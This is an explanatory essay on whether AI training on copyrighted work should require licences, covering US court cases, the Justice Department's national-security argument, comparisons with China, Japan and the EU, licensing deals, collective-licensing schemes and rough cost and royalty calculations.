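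They argue that licensing could reduce competition because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford it. Those companies would then share an "oligopoly on [large language model] training", while most of the fees would go to old media companies with huge archives. Small publishers would earn little from licences and have fewer AI tools to help them compete with the big newspapers.

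This is hard to reconcile with the security argument, because the companies ahead of China are some of the largest in the world. If they can afford licences and their smaller competitors can't, licensing may hurt competition at home without ending the country's lead. Both arguments could still be right if the next leader is now a start-up, as OpenAI and Anthropic once were, or if the fees slow down even the largest companies. The lawyers don't say which of these they have in mind.

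The department wants Stein to judge each act of copying separately. Its lawyers think training should easily be found lawful because it teaches a model statistical patterns and shows nothing to the public. If ChatGPT later prints part of an article, they say, the Times can sue over that, but a "tiny sliver" of such answers couldn't justify shutting down training. OpenAI says it found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

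The department also rejects Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution. It argues that he conflated training with output, and that copyright doesn't protect the Times from losing readers to an AI-written article that doesn't copy the paper's expression. Its lawyers call his analysis "deeply flawed" and note that he developed it without proper briefing from the parties.

They illustrate the point with Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They argue that by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. This isn't quite fair to Chhabria, who had already rejected Alsup's similar comparison with schoolchildren. The same answer applies here, since one essayist can't flood a market.

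In a footnote, the government "takes no position" on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. It also declines to say whether compulsory payment would be an existential threat to the American AI industry, and claims only that it would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. So the administration supports OpenAI's legal defence without adopting the company's claim that the race would be over. In the same footnote, the government acknowledges that publishers have sold developers access to paywalled and real-time material, and can continue to do so whatever the court decides about training.

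IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* notes that the filing leaves out how a developer got its copies. That matters to OpenAI because Stein has refused to strike out authors' claims that the company downloaded books from pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

Sag, who generally favours fair use for training, agrees with most of the filing but finds its division between training and output too rigid. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that produces stories with Rowling's characters, plots and phrasing. He writes that it would be artificial to claim those stories are no evidence of why the developer copied the books. He would be surprised if a judge openly cited national security as a reason for reading the fair-use statute one way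 or the other, but not if it influenced judges "below the surface".

Officials in Washington don't all agree with the department. In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that whether training is fair use depends on the facts. It thought fair use was unlikely when a developer copies works from pirate sites to produce competing material, especially if licences are reasonably available. Shortly afterwards the administration tried to remove its head, Shira Perlmutter, who has kept her job while she challenges the removal in court. The Justice Department told Stein that her reasoning was "threadbare" and deserved no deference.

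### Two patriotic arguments

The Human Artistry Campaign and OpenAI both want the United States to keep its lead in AI. In the launch text that Allegro printed, the coalition wrote that America must reward its creators "to retain its AI superiority". OpenAI thinks America will lose its lead if developers have to pay for training data, while the coalition thinks this will happen if they don't pay, because creators will stop producing the work that models learn from. The coalition never mentions China in that text, and its argument that leaving artists unpaid will lead to national decline depends on model collapse, for which there is little evidence so far.

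Other rights holders have answered the argument about China. In March 2025, dozens of newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital ran editorials attacking the OpenAI and Google proposals, according to Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025). Their main point, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, was that protecting owners' rights "is precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China". Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, made a similar argument in reply to Trump's speech. He granted that much is made of competition with China but said that "America's advantage is ingenuity" and creativity, according to Publishers Weekly's *News Corp Chief Robert Thomson Stands Up for Copyright* (2025).

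The editorial argues on principle that a country objecting to China's disregard for property shouldn't adopt it, just as it wouldn't use forced labour because a competitor did. Someone can accept this, believe that licensing would slow American AI, and still think the delay worth it. This argument is more robust than the coalition's because it doesn't depend on a forecast, but it doesn't help a legislator who wants to know how long the delay would be.

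Lehane's letter makes the principle harder for OpenAI to dismiss. He complained that the Chinese Communist Party treats violations of American intellectual property "as a feature, not a flaw", a few pages before asking the government to protect OpenAI's use of other people's copyrighted work. He would answer that this use is fair and therefore not a violation, but whether it is fair is the question before the court.

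The best reply to the creators comes from outside the AI companies. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy*, published after the Anthropic and Meta rulings in 2025, observes that Washington and Beijing are competing and "only one will heed these consequential rulings". If Chinese tools became better as a result and won the world market, China would set the norms for AI, including those on copyright. American authors would then have less protection in practice, despite having won in court. This argument holds only if copyright makes enough of a difference to decide who wins the market. The law professor Edward Lee drew a more modest conclusion in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025). He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for courts and Congress to avoid sweeping rules, but accepted that some training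 might be unfair.

### What does China require?

China's written rules on training data are stricter than America's. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights. China's copyright statute has no general exception for training. A 2024 technical standard also calls for developers to check their training material for infringement and to appoint someone responsible for it.

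Chinese courts have mostly ruled on what AI models generate rather than how they are trained. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The judges refused to order it to remove Ultraman from the training data, because another company had trained the model. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform partly responsible for Ultraman pictures that its users made with small add-on models, but indicated more tolerance for training itself. Neither ruling required a developer to license its training data. In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court heard a suit that raised that issue more directly, brought by four illustrators against the company behind the app Xiaohongshu.

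Chinese enforcement looks weak where it would matter most. In a 2024 paper on a model that reads images and text, DeepSeek's researchers openly listed e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, among their training material, evidently unworried about a Chinese regulator. So Trump was roughly right about what Chinese developers do, though not about what Chinese rules require. Anthropic and Meta had been doing roughly the same thing, so pirated books gave neither country much of an advantage over the other.

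Chinese companies can't ignore American copyright completely if they want American customers. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax in a federal court in California over its image and video generator. Winning damages from a company with few assets in the United States is harder than winning them from Google. But a court can make it difficult for such a company to do business with Americans, which weakens the claim that only American companies have to heed American rulings.

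### What do other countries allow?

Japan is about as permissive as any large economy. Since 2019 its copyright law has let companies copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, as long as the purpose isn't for people to enjoy the works. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Official guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. The guidance also excludes training meant to reproduce a particular creator's expression. Singapore has allowed commercial data analysis since 2021 if the company has lawful access to the work, and owners can't override this by contract.

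Google (2025) told the British government that it was "no coincidence" that AI had taken root in countries with fair use or with exceptions like those of Japan and Singapore. But the leading models come from the United States, where the law is unsettled, and China, where the rules are restrictive on paper. Japan has had one of the world's clearest permissions for seven years and hasn't produced a serious rival to either. This pattern shows that other things matter much more than copyright law, though not that the law is irrelevant.

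The European Union lets companies mine text and data unless the owner opts out. The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act builds on this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to a recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding in itself, this applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe, wherever they trained it, so that nobody gains an advantage there by using lower standards. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, holding that GPT-4 had memorised song lyrics and that the mining exception didn't cover this. OpenAI has appealed.

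The European approach is a possible but incomplete answer to the argument about China. If a country applies its standard to every model on its market, foreign developers must meet the same requirements as local ones to sell there. But a Chinese company could still use a model trained on unlicensed data at home or sell it in countries without such a rule. Anyone can also download a Chinese open-weight model, wherever its developer does business.

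Copyright is territorial, so American developers that found American law too strict could also copy works and train models in a country with looser rules, such as Japan. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, reports that he and Peter Yu found no true consensus among countries but "an international equilibrium", and he wanted the American plan to affirm broad exceptions for training. If American courts departed from that equilibrium, some data centres and jobs might go to Japan or Singapore. The United States would lose that investment to allies, but the companies would still be American.

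### How big is the lead, and what drives it?

Epoch AI calculated at the beginning of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, but they were still some months behind the best American ones.

The gap in computing power is much wider. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, since a company can spread training across several places,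 but it does suggest that Chinese developers' main difficulty is their shortage of chips. If Google is right, American developers are short of electricity instead, and neither shortage has anything to do with copyright.

Chinese developers are only a few months behind despite having far less computing power, so they must be compensating in some other way. They may be using more efficient methods, or learning from what American companies publish or from the answers American models give. Better access to data may also be helping them, and if it is, OpenAI's argument is stronger than the figures on chips suggest.

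Copyrighted books improve models. Lee cites internal messages in which Meta's developers called the pirate library LibGen "essential" for matching the best models. If American companies had to delete all such books while Chinese companies kept them, the American models would presumably become somewhat worse. Companies that paid for the books would spend money but avoid that loss of quality.

### When Chinese developers train on American models

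American AI companies have themselves accused Chinese developers of unauthorised training through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its abilities.

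Artists will easily see how distillation resembles AI training on their work. A competitor takes text that a company spent much money and skill producing, trains a model on it without permission, and sells a product that draws away some of the company's customers. If that wrongs Anthropic, a novelist might ask why training on her book didn't wrong her. The distillers may even have paid for access to Claude, whereas Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries.

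The novelist has the stronger legal claim, however, because she owns a copyright in her book. American law gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote without a human author, so an AI company usually can't sue a distiller for copying its chatbot's answers. It has to rely on fraud law and on its contract with the user, which typically forbids using the answers to build a competing model. The uses also differ, since a distilled chatbot is meant to replace the chatbot it learned from, much as Ross meant its search engine to replace Westlaw, whereas a chatbot rarely replaces a novel.

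An AI company can object to distillation without contradicting itself if it says that anyone may learn from published text and that nobody may lie to get an account or break a contract. But many newspapers' terms of use also forbid AI training, and many website owners ask crawlers to stay away. A company that holds Chinese developers to its own terms has little excuse for ignoring a publisher's. The comparison shows that AI companies take the consent argument seriously when the work is theirs, though it doesn't prove that training is theft.

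Suppose an American company pays $1 billion for archives that no one else can use, and its model gets better at history and law. A Chinese developer who distils that model gets part of the improvement for the price of the queries. This supports Lehane's worry that American companies would have to pay for data that Chinese companies use for free. But it also suggests that better protection against fake accounts might do more to preserve the American lead than letting American companies use books for free, because a distiller copies the result of all the company's work, including the computing that China finds hardest to match.

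### What would licences cost?

Both sides can find a number that suits them. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. Its $1.5 billion settlement with authors comes to

$1.5 billion ÷ $895 billion ≈ 0.17%.

Put that way, paying creators looks trivial. But the publishers in the New York cases assert rights in 10.8 million works against OpenAI, and at $3,000 each, about what Anthropic is paying per book, the bill would be

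10.8 million × $3,000 = $32.4 billion.

Anthropic's settlement compensates authors for past piracy and doesn't license their work for training future models. It also covers no music, films, photographs or news, and Anthropic would have to pay for licences for new material every year. The $895 billion in commitments is spending Anthropic has promised over a period of years, not money it already has. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss.

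The $32.4 billion figure is also misleading because it applies a per-book price of $3,000 to 10.8 million works that, as PPC Land makes clear, are news articles. If a typical book has 80,000 words, $3,000 is 3.75 cents a word. At that rate, an 800-word article would cost $30 and all 10.8 million would cost $324 million, a hundredth of the original figure. This calculation shows how much the total depends on what counts as a work. It isn't an estimate of licence prices, because news goes out of date and owners of rare material can charge more per word.

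Damages are the real danger for OpenAI. American law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 10.8 million works, the minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum $1.62 trillion. A court is unlikely to award anything near the maximum. Many of the articles may not qualify for these damages. The law also counts the parts of a compilation as one work, so the total could shrink a great deal if a judge treated each day's newspaper as a compilation. Book authors' claims would add to the total. A penalty of tens of billions of dollars for past copying could hurt an American company badly, and a Chinese competitor would probably never pay one. This part of the race argument is serious, but it supports limiting damages, which Congress could do while still requiring licences in future.

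A rough calculation shows how large yearly fees would have to be to matter for the lead. Suppose that how good a company's models are depends on the resources it puts into them, and that those resources grow by a factor of g every year. If licences take a share s of the resources, the company reaches each level later than it otherwise would, by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g) years.

If resources double every year (g = 2) and licences take 5% of them, the delay is 0.074 years, or 27 days. Faster growth makes the delay shorter. For a company that spends $50 billion a year, 5% is $2.5 billion, which is more each year than the whole Anthropic settlement. Licences would have to take about a third of the company's spending to wipe out a seven-month lead. Lehane wrote in his letter that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, which also implies that a small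 cut in resources makes very little difference.

The calculation assumes that the company can buy what it wants, but Sag argues that licensing can handle millions of rights, as it does in music, but "won't scale into the billions". Even if finding and signing up the owner of each work cost only $20, doing so for a billion works would cost $20 billion before any creator was paid. Many owners would be impossible to find. If the law then forbade training on their work, developers would lose material that nobody was trying to withhold. The formula doesn't include that loss, which may be the best practical reason to fear a strict licensing rule.

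### Small developers

Flat fees would burden small developers more than large ones. If a publisher charged every developer $5 million for its archive, a company with a budget of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it, but a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter of its money on one publisher. A royalty of 2% of revenue would be easier on the start-up, which might owe almost nothing until it had customers. The Justice Department's concern about an oligopoly is therefore reasonable for flat fees but much weaker for royalties.

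A small company may be unable to get a license. Ross asked to license Westlaw's material, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. The start-up shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, more than five years before the appeals court ruled. Such long uncertainty is expensive under any rule that judges apply case by case, including fair use, and a large company can bear it much more easily.

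The usual argument about the rivalry with China overlooks small developers. A start-up that can't afford to train its own model can build on a published one, and many of the best published models are Chinese. If licensing made it too expensive for smaller American companies to publish models, more of the world's software might run on Chinese ones. The United States could then lose influence over what most people use, even if it still had the best models. Lehane was already worried in 2025 that China would press countries to adopt DeepSeek's models.

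### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful experiment would be to train two large models with the same computing power, one on everything a developer normally uses and the other without the unlicensed works. Researchers could then express the difference in performance as months of ordinary progress and compare it with the lead over China. Comma, the model trained without any unlicensed text, provides only weak evidence because it is small and its developers couldn't buy archives as OpenAI could. AI companies could run the experiment and would have a strong reason to publish the result if it helped them.

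Court rulings will provide another test. If OpenAI loses in New York, researchers can watch whether American companies delay new models, move their training abroad or lose investment, and whether Chinese companies catch up faster than before. They would have to separate these effects from those of changes in chip supply, which could easily be larger. Comparing different kinds of model would help. Copyright would be a likely cause if Chinese companies gained ground in video and music, where American owners sue most readily, but not in mathematics or programming. Equal gains in everything would probably have another cause.

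The coalition needs evidence of its own that developers who pay for licences get enough new or better human work in return to improve their models, and that those who don't pay eventually fall behind. Anthropic has remained one of the leading developers since agreeing to its settlement in 2025, which suggests that a payment of that size is affordable but doesn't show that paying made Claude any better.

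## Can licensing give both advanced AI and paid creators?

AI companies have been buying licences for creative work since 2023, and their models have kept improving. So the declaration's claim that "it is possible to have it all" is true in at least a modest sense, because a company can pay some creators and still build a leading model. But no company could pay everyone whose words or pictures are on the web. The realistic proposals cover professional work, such as books, news, recordings and films, and even there much of the money might go to companies rather than to the people who signed the declaration.

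### What AI companies have bought

*The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) traces the media deals to July 2023, when the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI. It puts the total value of the deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had signed by late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies rarely publish prices, so most known sums come from newspaper reports.

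| Deal | Reported price | What the licence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Live access to users' posts, including for training |
| Taylor & Francis's owner and Microsoft, May 2024 | $10 million at first, with later payments | Academic books and articles, to improve AI systems |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | New and archived articles, for ChatGPT's answers and to "enhance" OpenAI's products |
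| Lionsgate and Runway, September 2024 | Undisclosed | Training a private video model on the studio's films and shows, for the studio's own use |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | Training on older non-fiction, if the author agrees |
| The New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, plus summaries and extracts in products such as Alexa |
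| Universal Music and Udio, October 2025 | Undisclosed | Training, and songs that stay inside Udio's app |
| The three major record companies and Klay, November 2025 | Undisclosed | Training a music model on licensed recordings |
| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants for more shares | Users' videos of more than 200 Disney characters |

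Some of these licences cover past work that a developer copies once to train a model. Others cover a continuing supply of new material, or what the product may show its users. Disney's licence was of the last kind and depended on Sora, the video service that OpenAI closed a few months later.

Licensing has continued in 2026. In its October brief to Judge Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) cites a January partnership between Universal and the chip maker Nvidia, and an August partnership between Princeton University Press and the licensing company Cashmere.

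### Paying for access and paying to train

Suppose an AI company pays a newspaper with a paywall $20 million a year for a reliable feed of articles, permission to summarise today's news for its users, and permission to train on the archive. If courts decide that training is fair use, the company no longer needs permission to train, but it still needs the feed and probably still wants the summaries. The total price doesn't show how much was for training, which could be almost nothing.

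Reddit is Sag's best example. Its users own the copyright in their posts and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence, so Reddit could not sue Google for infringing that copyright. Google pays Reddit anyway, because an official connection is more reliable than scraping, which can fail whenever a website changes its layout, and because a company with permission is harder to sue for breaking the site's terms. He thinks OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild, similarly pay for access to paywalled articles and the right to deliver summaries.

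Live access raises its own copyright problem. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's court ruling, the system typically searches the web, fetches about a dozen articles and writes an answer from them. Sag thinks such answers quote or closely paraphrase their sources often enough to justify licences, even if training doesn't require them. The Wikimedia Foundation also distinguishes retrieval from training in its brief, and wants chatbots that fetch pages to obey the pages' licences, according to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

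*Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2025) suggests that large AI companies might also buy licences they don't legally need to raise their rivals' costs. If every big company pays publishers, a start-up that relies on fair use looks like a thief and is easier to target with a lawsuit. The theory is plausible, though a company facing dozens of copyright suits also has a simpler reason to seek good relations with publishers.

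The campaign's side answers that companies are buying training rights, even if the same deals cover other things. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, argues that a workable market for licensing music for AI training already exists and that making Anthropic use it wouldn't stop AI development. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) quotes a brief in which book and journal publishers told Judge Stein that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable".

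The Copyright Alliance's evidence of a market for training licences includes Getty Images' 2025 contract with the search company Perplexity, but that contract is a licence to display Getty's pictures to users. The HarperCollins deal is much stronger evidence. Anyone can buy those books in a shop and scan them, as Anthropic did with millions of others, so Microsoft didn't need to pay $5,000 a title for access and must have been paying mostly for permission.

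AI companies made the licensing deals of 2024 to 2026 without knowing whether they legally needed permission, so those deals are a poor guide to what they will pay once the law is settled. If the Supreme Court eventually rules that training is fair use, the price of a license that covers only training will probably fall close to zero. If it rules the other way, the price will rise and many more owners will sell.

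### Ways to license more than the big catalogues

Direct licensing deals work when one owner controls a lot of material. A lawyer who spends three months negotiating with Condé Nast can license Vogue, The New Yorker and Wired together. Negotiating that way with 50,000 individual illustrators is impractical, so other licensing systems have to replace individual bargaining with a general rule.

The music industry has used collecting societies for more than a century. Songwriters authorise a society such as ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, to license their songs. A radio station buys a blanket licence for the whole catalogue, and ASCAP divides the money according to what stations play. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses photocopying for publishers, already offers AI licences, though Sag doubts that all the owners have given it the necessary authority.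 In Britain, Publishers' Licensing Services is developing a scheme to give smaller publishers a place in the market, according to *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes*, a post by Newstex, which sells content licensing. American owners who set a joint price risk violating antitrust law, so the White House suggested in March that Congress let them bargain together.

An ordinary collecting society can license only its members' work. Nordic countries also use extended collective licensing, in which the law lets a society that represents enough of the owners in a field license everyone's work in that field. Non-members can claim their share of the fees or withdraw their work. A developer could then license all Danish novels, for example, through one body instead of tracking down each author or heir.

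Under a compulsory licence, like the one Congress created for player pianos, the law or a tribunal sets the price, and anyone who pays it may use the work. This would give developers certainty and creators money, but creators could not refuse to let their work be used.

Under an opt-out register, developers may train on anything unless its owner has objected in some standard way, which reverses the usual default. The law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed combining an opt-out with a levy on AI companies, so that people who did not opt out would be paid.

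In May 2026 Cate Blanchett, who signed the declaration, and three others launched a similar but voluntary scheme. Their non-profit, RSL Media, lets anyone record in machine-readable form whether AI systems may use their work, voice, likeness or characters. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) notes that a major talent agency and several famous actors support it. Because RSL Media records permission as well as refusal, it could become the front end of a licensing market, but it can't make developers check the record. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that the court in the OpenAI cases found the robots.txt instructions on websites to be "merely requests". The court dismissed a publisher's claim that ignoring them amounted to breaking a digital lock.

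### Can anyone license the whole internet?

The 56 outside briefs in the OpenAI cases discuss the licensing market more than any other issue, according to a count that Kang cites. Sag (2026) takes the strongest position against licensing in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, arguing that clearing the rights to everything a leading model trains on is "literally impossible", however much money the companies have.

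He reasons that a single work is worth close to nothing in a collection of trillions of tokens. For most works, finding the owner, agreeing on terms and sending a payment would cost more than the payment itself, so no deal would happen even if both sides were willing.

Large owners avoid this problem, but Sag thinks they are too few and have too little text. He and Peter Yu calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used to train Llama 3. All of that text would be newspaper prose, and a general model needs variety.

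He also thinks ASCAP is a poor model, partly because it pays far fewer people than a fund for AI training might owe. ASCAP can also tell which songs stations play, and it saves money by not writing cheques for less than $100 or making direct deposits of less than $1. But nobody can reliably trace which training texts contributed to a chatbot's answer. Sag's brief cites an August 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who found that image generators' outputs are often impossible to attribute. Without that information, a fund would have to divide its money by some cruder measure, and he predicts it would operate more like a tax than a licence.

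The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency told Judge Stein the opposite, that training licences are workable. Hendrix lists the musician Nick Hexum among those who joined them. The agency is well placed to say this because it routinely arranges permission and pay for thousands of performers. But its clients have names that buyers will pay for, unlike the unknown people in Sag's hardest cases.

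Publishers' advocates have a better answer, which is to ask for licensing of professional work only. They say it is unfair to use the difficulty of licensing every forum post as an excuse for not licensing professional authors. There are few enough book, journal and news publishers to make licensing manageable, and the AI companies can afford it. This narrower demand also fits the declaration, whose signatories are professional artists who never asked anyone to pay for everything on the internet.

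Sag would reply that a model trained only on public-domain and licensed text couldn't match the leading models, and he is probably right. But a developer could license the work professionals offer and rely on fair use for the forum posts. His argument shows that licences can't replace fair use everywhere, though Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins shows that licensing books can be practical.

The U.S. Copyright Office came close to this middle position in its May 2025 report. It found voluntary licensing workable in some fields but doubted that it could cover every kind of training. The Office wrote that training without a licence when one is available should count against a developer under the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market. If the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. The Office advised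 the government to let the market develop without intervention for now, and to consider extended collective licensing if no market emerged in a particular field. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes this analysis as more cautious than the Justice Department's.

Under the Office's approach, the best-organised industries would, oddly, have the strongest rights. Record companies, with three big sellers and a long history of licensing, could demand payment. Amateur photographers might get nothing because they have no collecting society and no idea who copied them. This would give them a strong incentive to organise.

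### Models that avoid unlicensed work

Researchers have tested, mostly on a small scale, how well models perform when trained only on permitted material. The best-documented text model of this kind is EleutherAI's Comma. One way to compare it with other models is by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Released | Size | Training tokens | MMLU score |
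|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | June 2025 | 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | About 50% |
| Meta's Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | About 46% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (base version) | April 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | About 77% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 90% |

Comma scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on MMLU and was better at programming, but it did worse on some tests of common sense. So permitted text isn't obviously worse, token for token, than the text Meta used in 2023.

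Qwen3, which came out at about the same time as Comma, scored far higher, but it also trained on 18 times as many tokens. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using only openly licensed text from the effect of using less text. The two are related, because Comma's makers had to repeat some of their sources many times to reach two trillion tokens, and there may not be enough openly licensed text for a much larger model.

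Sag doesn't think models like this prove anything about the leading ones. That is a fair warning, but it applies equally to anyone who says licensed models can't succeed.

A slightly weaker standard is to train on the web but respect owners who object. In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They left out of the training data any sites that had blocked AI crawlers, including pages copied before the block. On general language tests, the largest version roughly matched a Llama model of the same size from 14 months earlier, but it did worse on tests of knowledge.

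Dongyang Fan and colleagues at EPFL measured the effect of such objections more directly. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without material from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Removing the material made almost no difference to general knowledge, but models trained without the major scientific publishers did worse in biomedicine. If larger models behave similarly, a developer could honour most refusals with little loss of performance and would have good reason to buy licences from specialist publishers.

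Image generators seem to need less training data. In 2023, CommonCanvas trained one on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, and human raters judged it about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, a popular model from 2022. In music, the three major record companies control a large share of the recordings listeners know, so a developer such as Klay can license that share from three sellers. "Having it all" is therefore easiest in music, though AI-made songs may also compete most directly with the people whose work trained the model.

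### Opting out of a theft

The press release calls for a right to opt out of training, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of theft. Taking property without permission is theft even if the owner never objected in advance. If training without consent is stealing, developers should need a creator's permission first, even if the creator has not opted out.

The Copyright Office agreed with creators that an opt-out system conflicts with the basic principle that an owner must consent to any use the law reserves to her. Opting out also has practical problems. An illustrator can add an instruction to her own website, but not to the hundreds of other sites where people have reposted her drawings. And if she opts out in 2027, that has no effect on a model that a company trained in 2025.

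The two demands are easier to reconcile if the opt-out is a safeguard within a licensing system. Under extended collective licensing, a novelist who doesn't want her books in any model, at any price, needs a way to withdraw. An opt-out would also make sense as a compromise, since it would be much better than nothing if the courts found training lawful. The coalition didn't explain in its press release which of these it meant.

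Some musicians' groups have since demanded more than that from their own business partners. In June 2026 more than 30 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to record companies, publishers and AI companies. The signatories included the Music Artists Coalition in the United States and the Ivors Academy in Britain. Houghton (2026) reports in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* that labels were writing to artists already under contract to say that AI deals would include them unless they objected. New artists were being offered contracts with broad AI clauses that they could not negotiate.

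The groups' demands included "No default opt-ins", a right to refuse without penalty, and a way to withdraw consent later. They also wanted to know what percentage of the money would go to the artist, the label and the AI company. A default opt-in would work like an opt-out system, including artists unless they objected, except that the record company would make that choice instead of the AI developer.

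### Who would be paid?

Suppose AI companies put $1 billion a year into a fund for everyone whose text they train on, and the fund pays by length. A work's share is

payment = fund × (tokens in the work ÷ tokens in the whole collection).

If Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were the whole collection, the author of a 100,000-word novel (about 133,000 tokens) would receive $8.87 a year. An 800-word article would earn about seven cents, and a 30-word social media post about a quarter of a cent. Under ASCAP's rules, the novelist would get her $8.87 by direct deposit, but almost everyone who had written only posts would get nothing. If administration cost $20 per author, it would cost more than even the novelist's payment.

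If the fund instead pays only for professionally published work, and that work makes up 5% of the tokens, every payment becomes 20 times as large. The novelist gets $177 a year and the article earns $1.42. HarperCollins's price of $5,000 for three years comes to $1,667 a year, and matching it for every novel in this example would take a fund of more than $9 billion.

Paying by length also badly undervalues some work. By Sag and Yu's figures, the Times publishes roughly 47 million tokens a year, which would earn it about $3,200 under the version of the fund that pays everyone. Amazon reportedly pays it at least $20 million a year, more than 6,000 times as much. Some of that is for archives, recipes, permission to show extracts and avoiding legal disputes, but Amazon clearly values some tokens more than others. A fund that paid more for quality would be fairer to good reporters, but its managers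 would have to decide what counts as quality.

Hogg and Garcia predict that if Congress treats training as theft, the main winners will be the largest rights holders, which have huge catalogues to sell, and the largest technology companies, which have the staff to negotiate. They expect independent labels, small publishers, start-ups and working artists to be marginalised. The Justice Department has made a similar argument about an oligopoly of AI companies. Hogg and Garcia don't oppose paying artists, but they want Congress to avoid mandates that "turn the entire internet into a toll road".

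The Copyright Alliance replied in IPWatchdog that independent artists would be even worse off with no right to sell. It said collective licensing of independent creators' work is an old problem with several practical solutions, but none can start in AI while developers insist on paying nothing. This is a good point, because artists have little reason to join a collecting society as long as buyers say there is no right to sell.

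So far, though, the sellers in the big deals look much as Hogg and Garcia would expect. Newstex notes that the economist Christian Peukert has argued that one-off contracts, without standard terms open to all, will concentrate both the AI industry and content production. A law that only required licences would give an independent illustrator the right to license her work but no buyer for it. She would also need a collecting society whose formula didn't send nearly all the money to its biggest members.

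The money also has to get from the copyright owner, often a record label, to the person who did the work. The HarperCollins deal handled this by letting each author say no and giving those who agreed half of the $5,000.

Licensing has been less simple in music. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents 70,000 players in the United States and Canada, is suing major labels over the Suno and Udio licences for breach of contract rather than copyright infringement. Session musicians typically own no part of the recordings they play on, so a court ruling that AI companies must license those recordings would give them nothing directly. Their share depends on what their union can get from the labels.

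The union is also trying to get it through bargaining. On 3 November 2026 it was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records on a new agreement for all major-label recording in the two countries. It wants labels to license musicians' playing for AI only with their consent, and it wants the musicians to be credited and paid.

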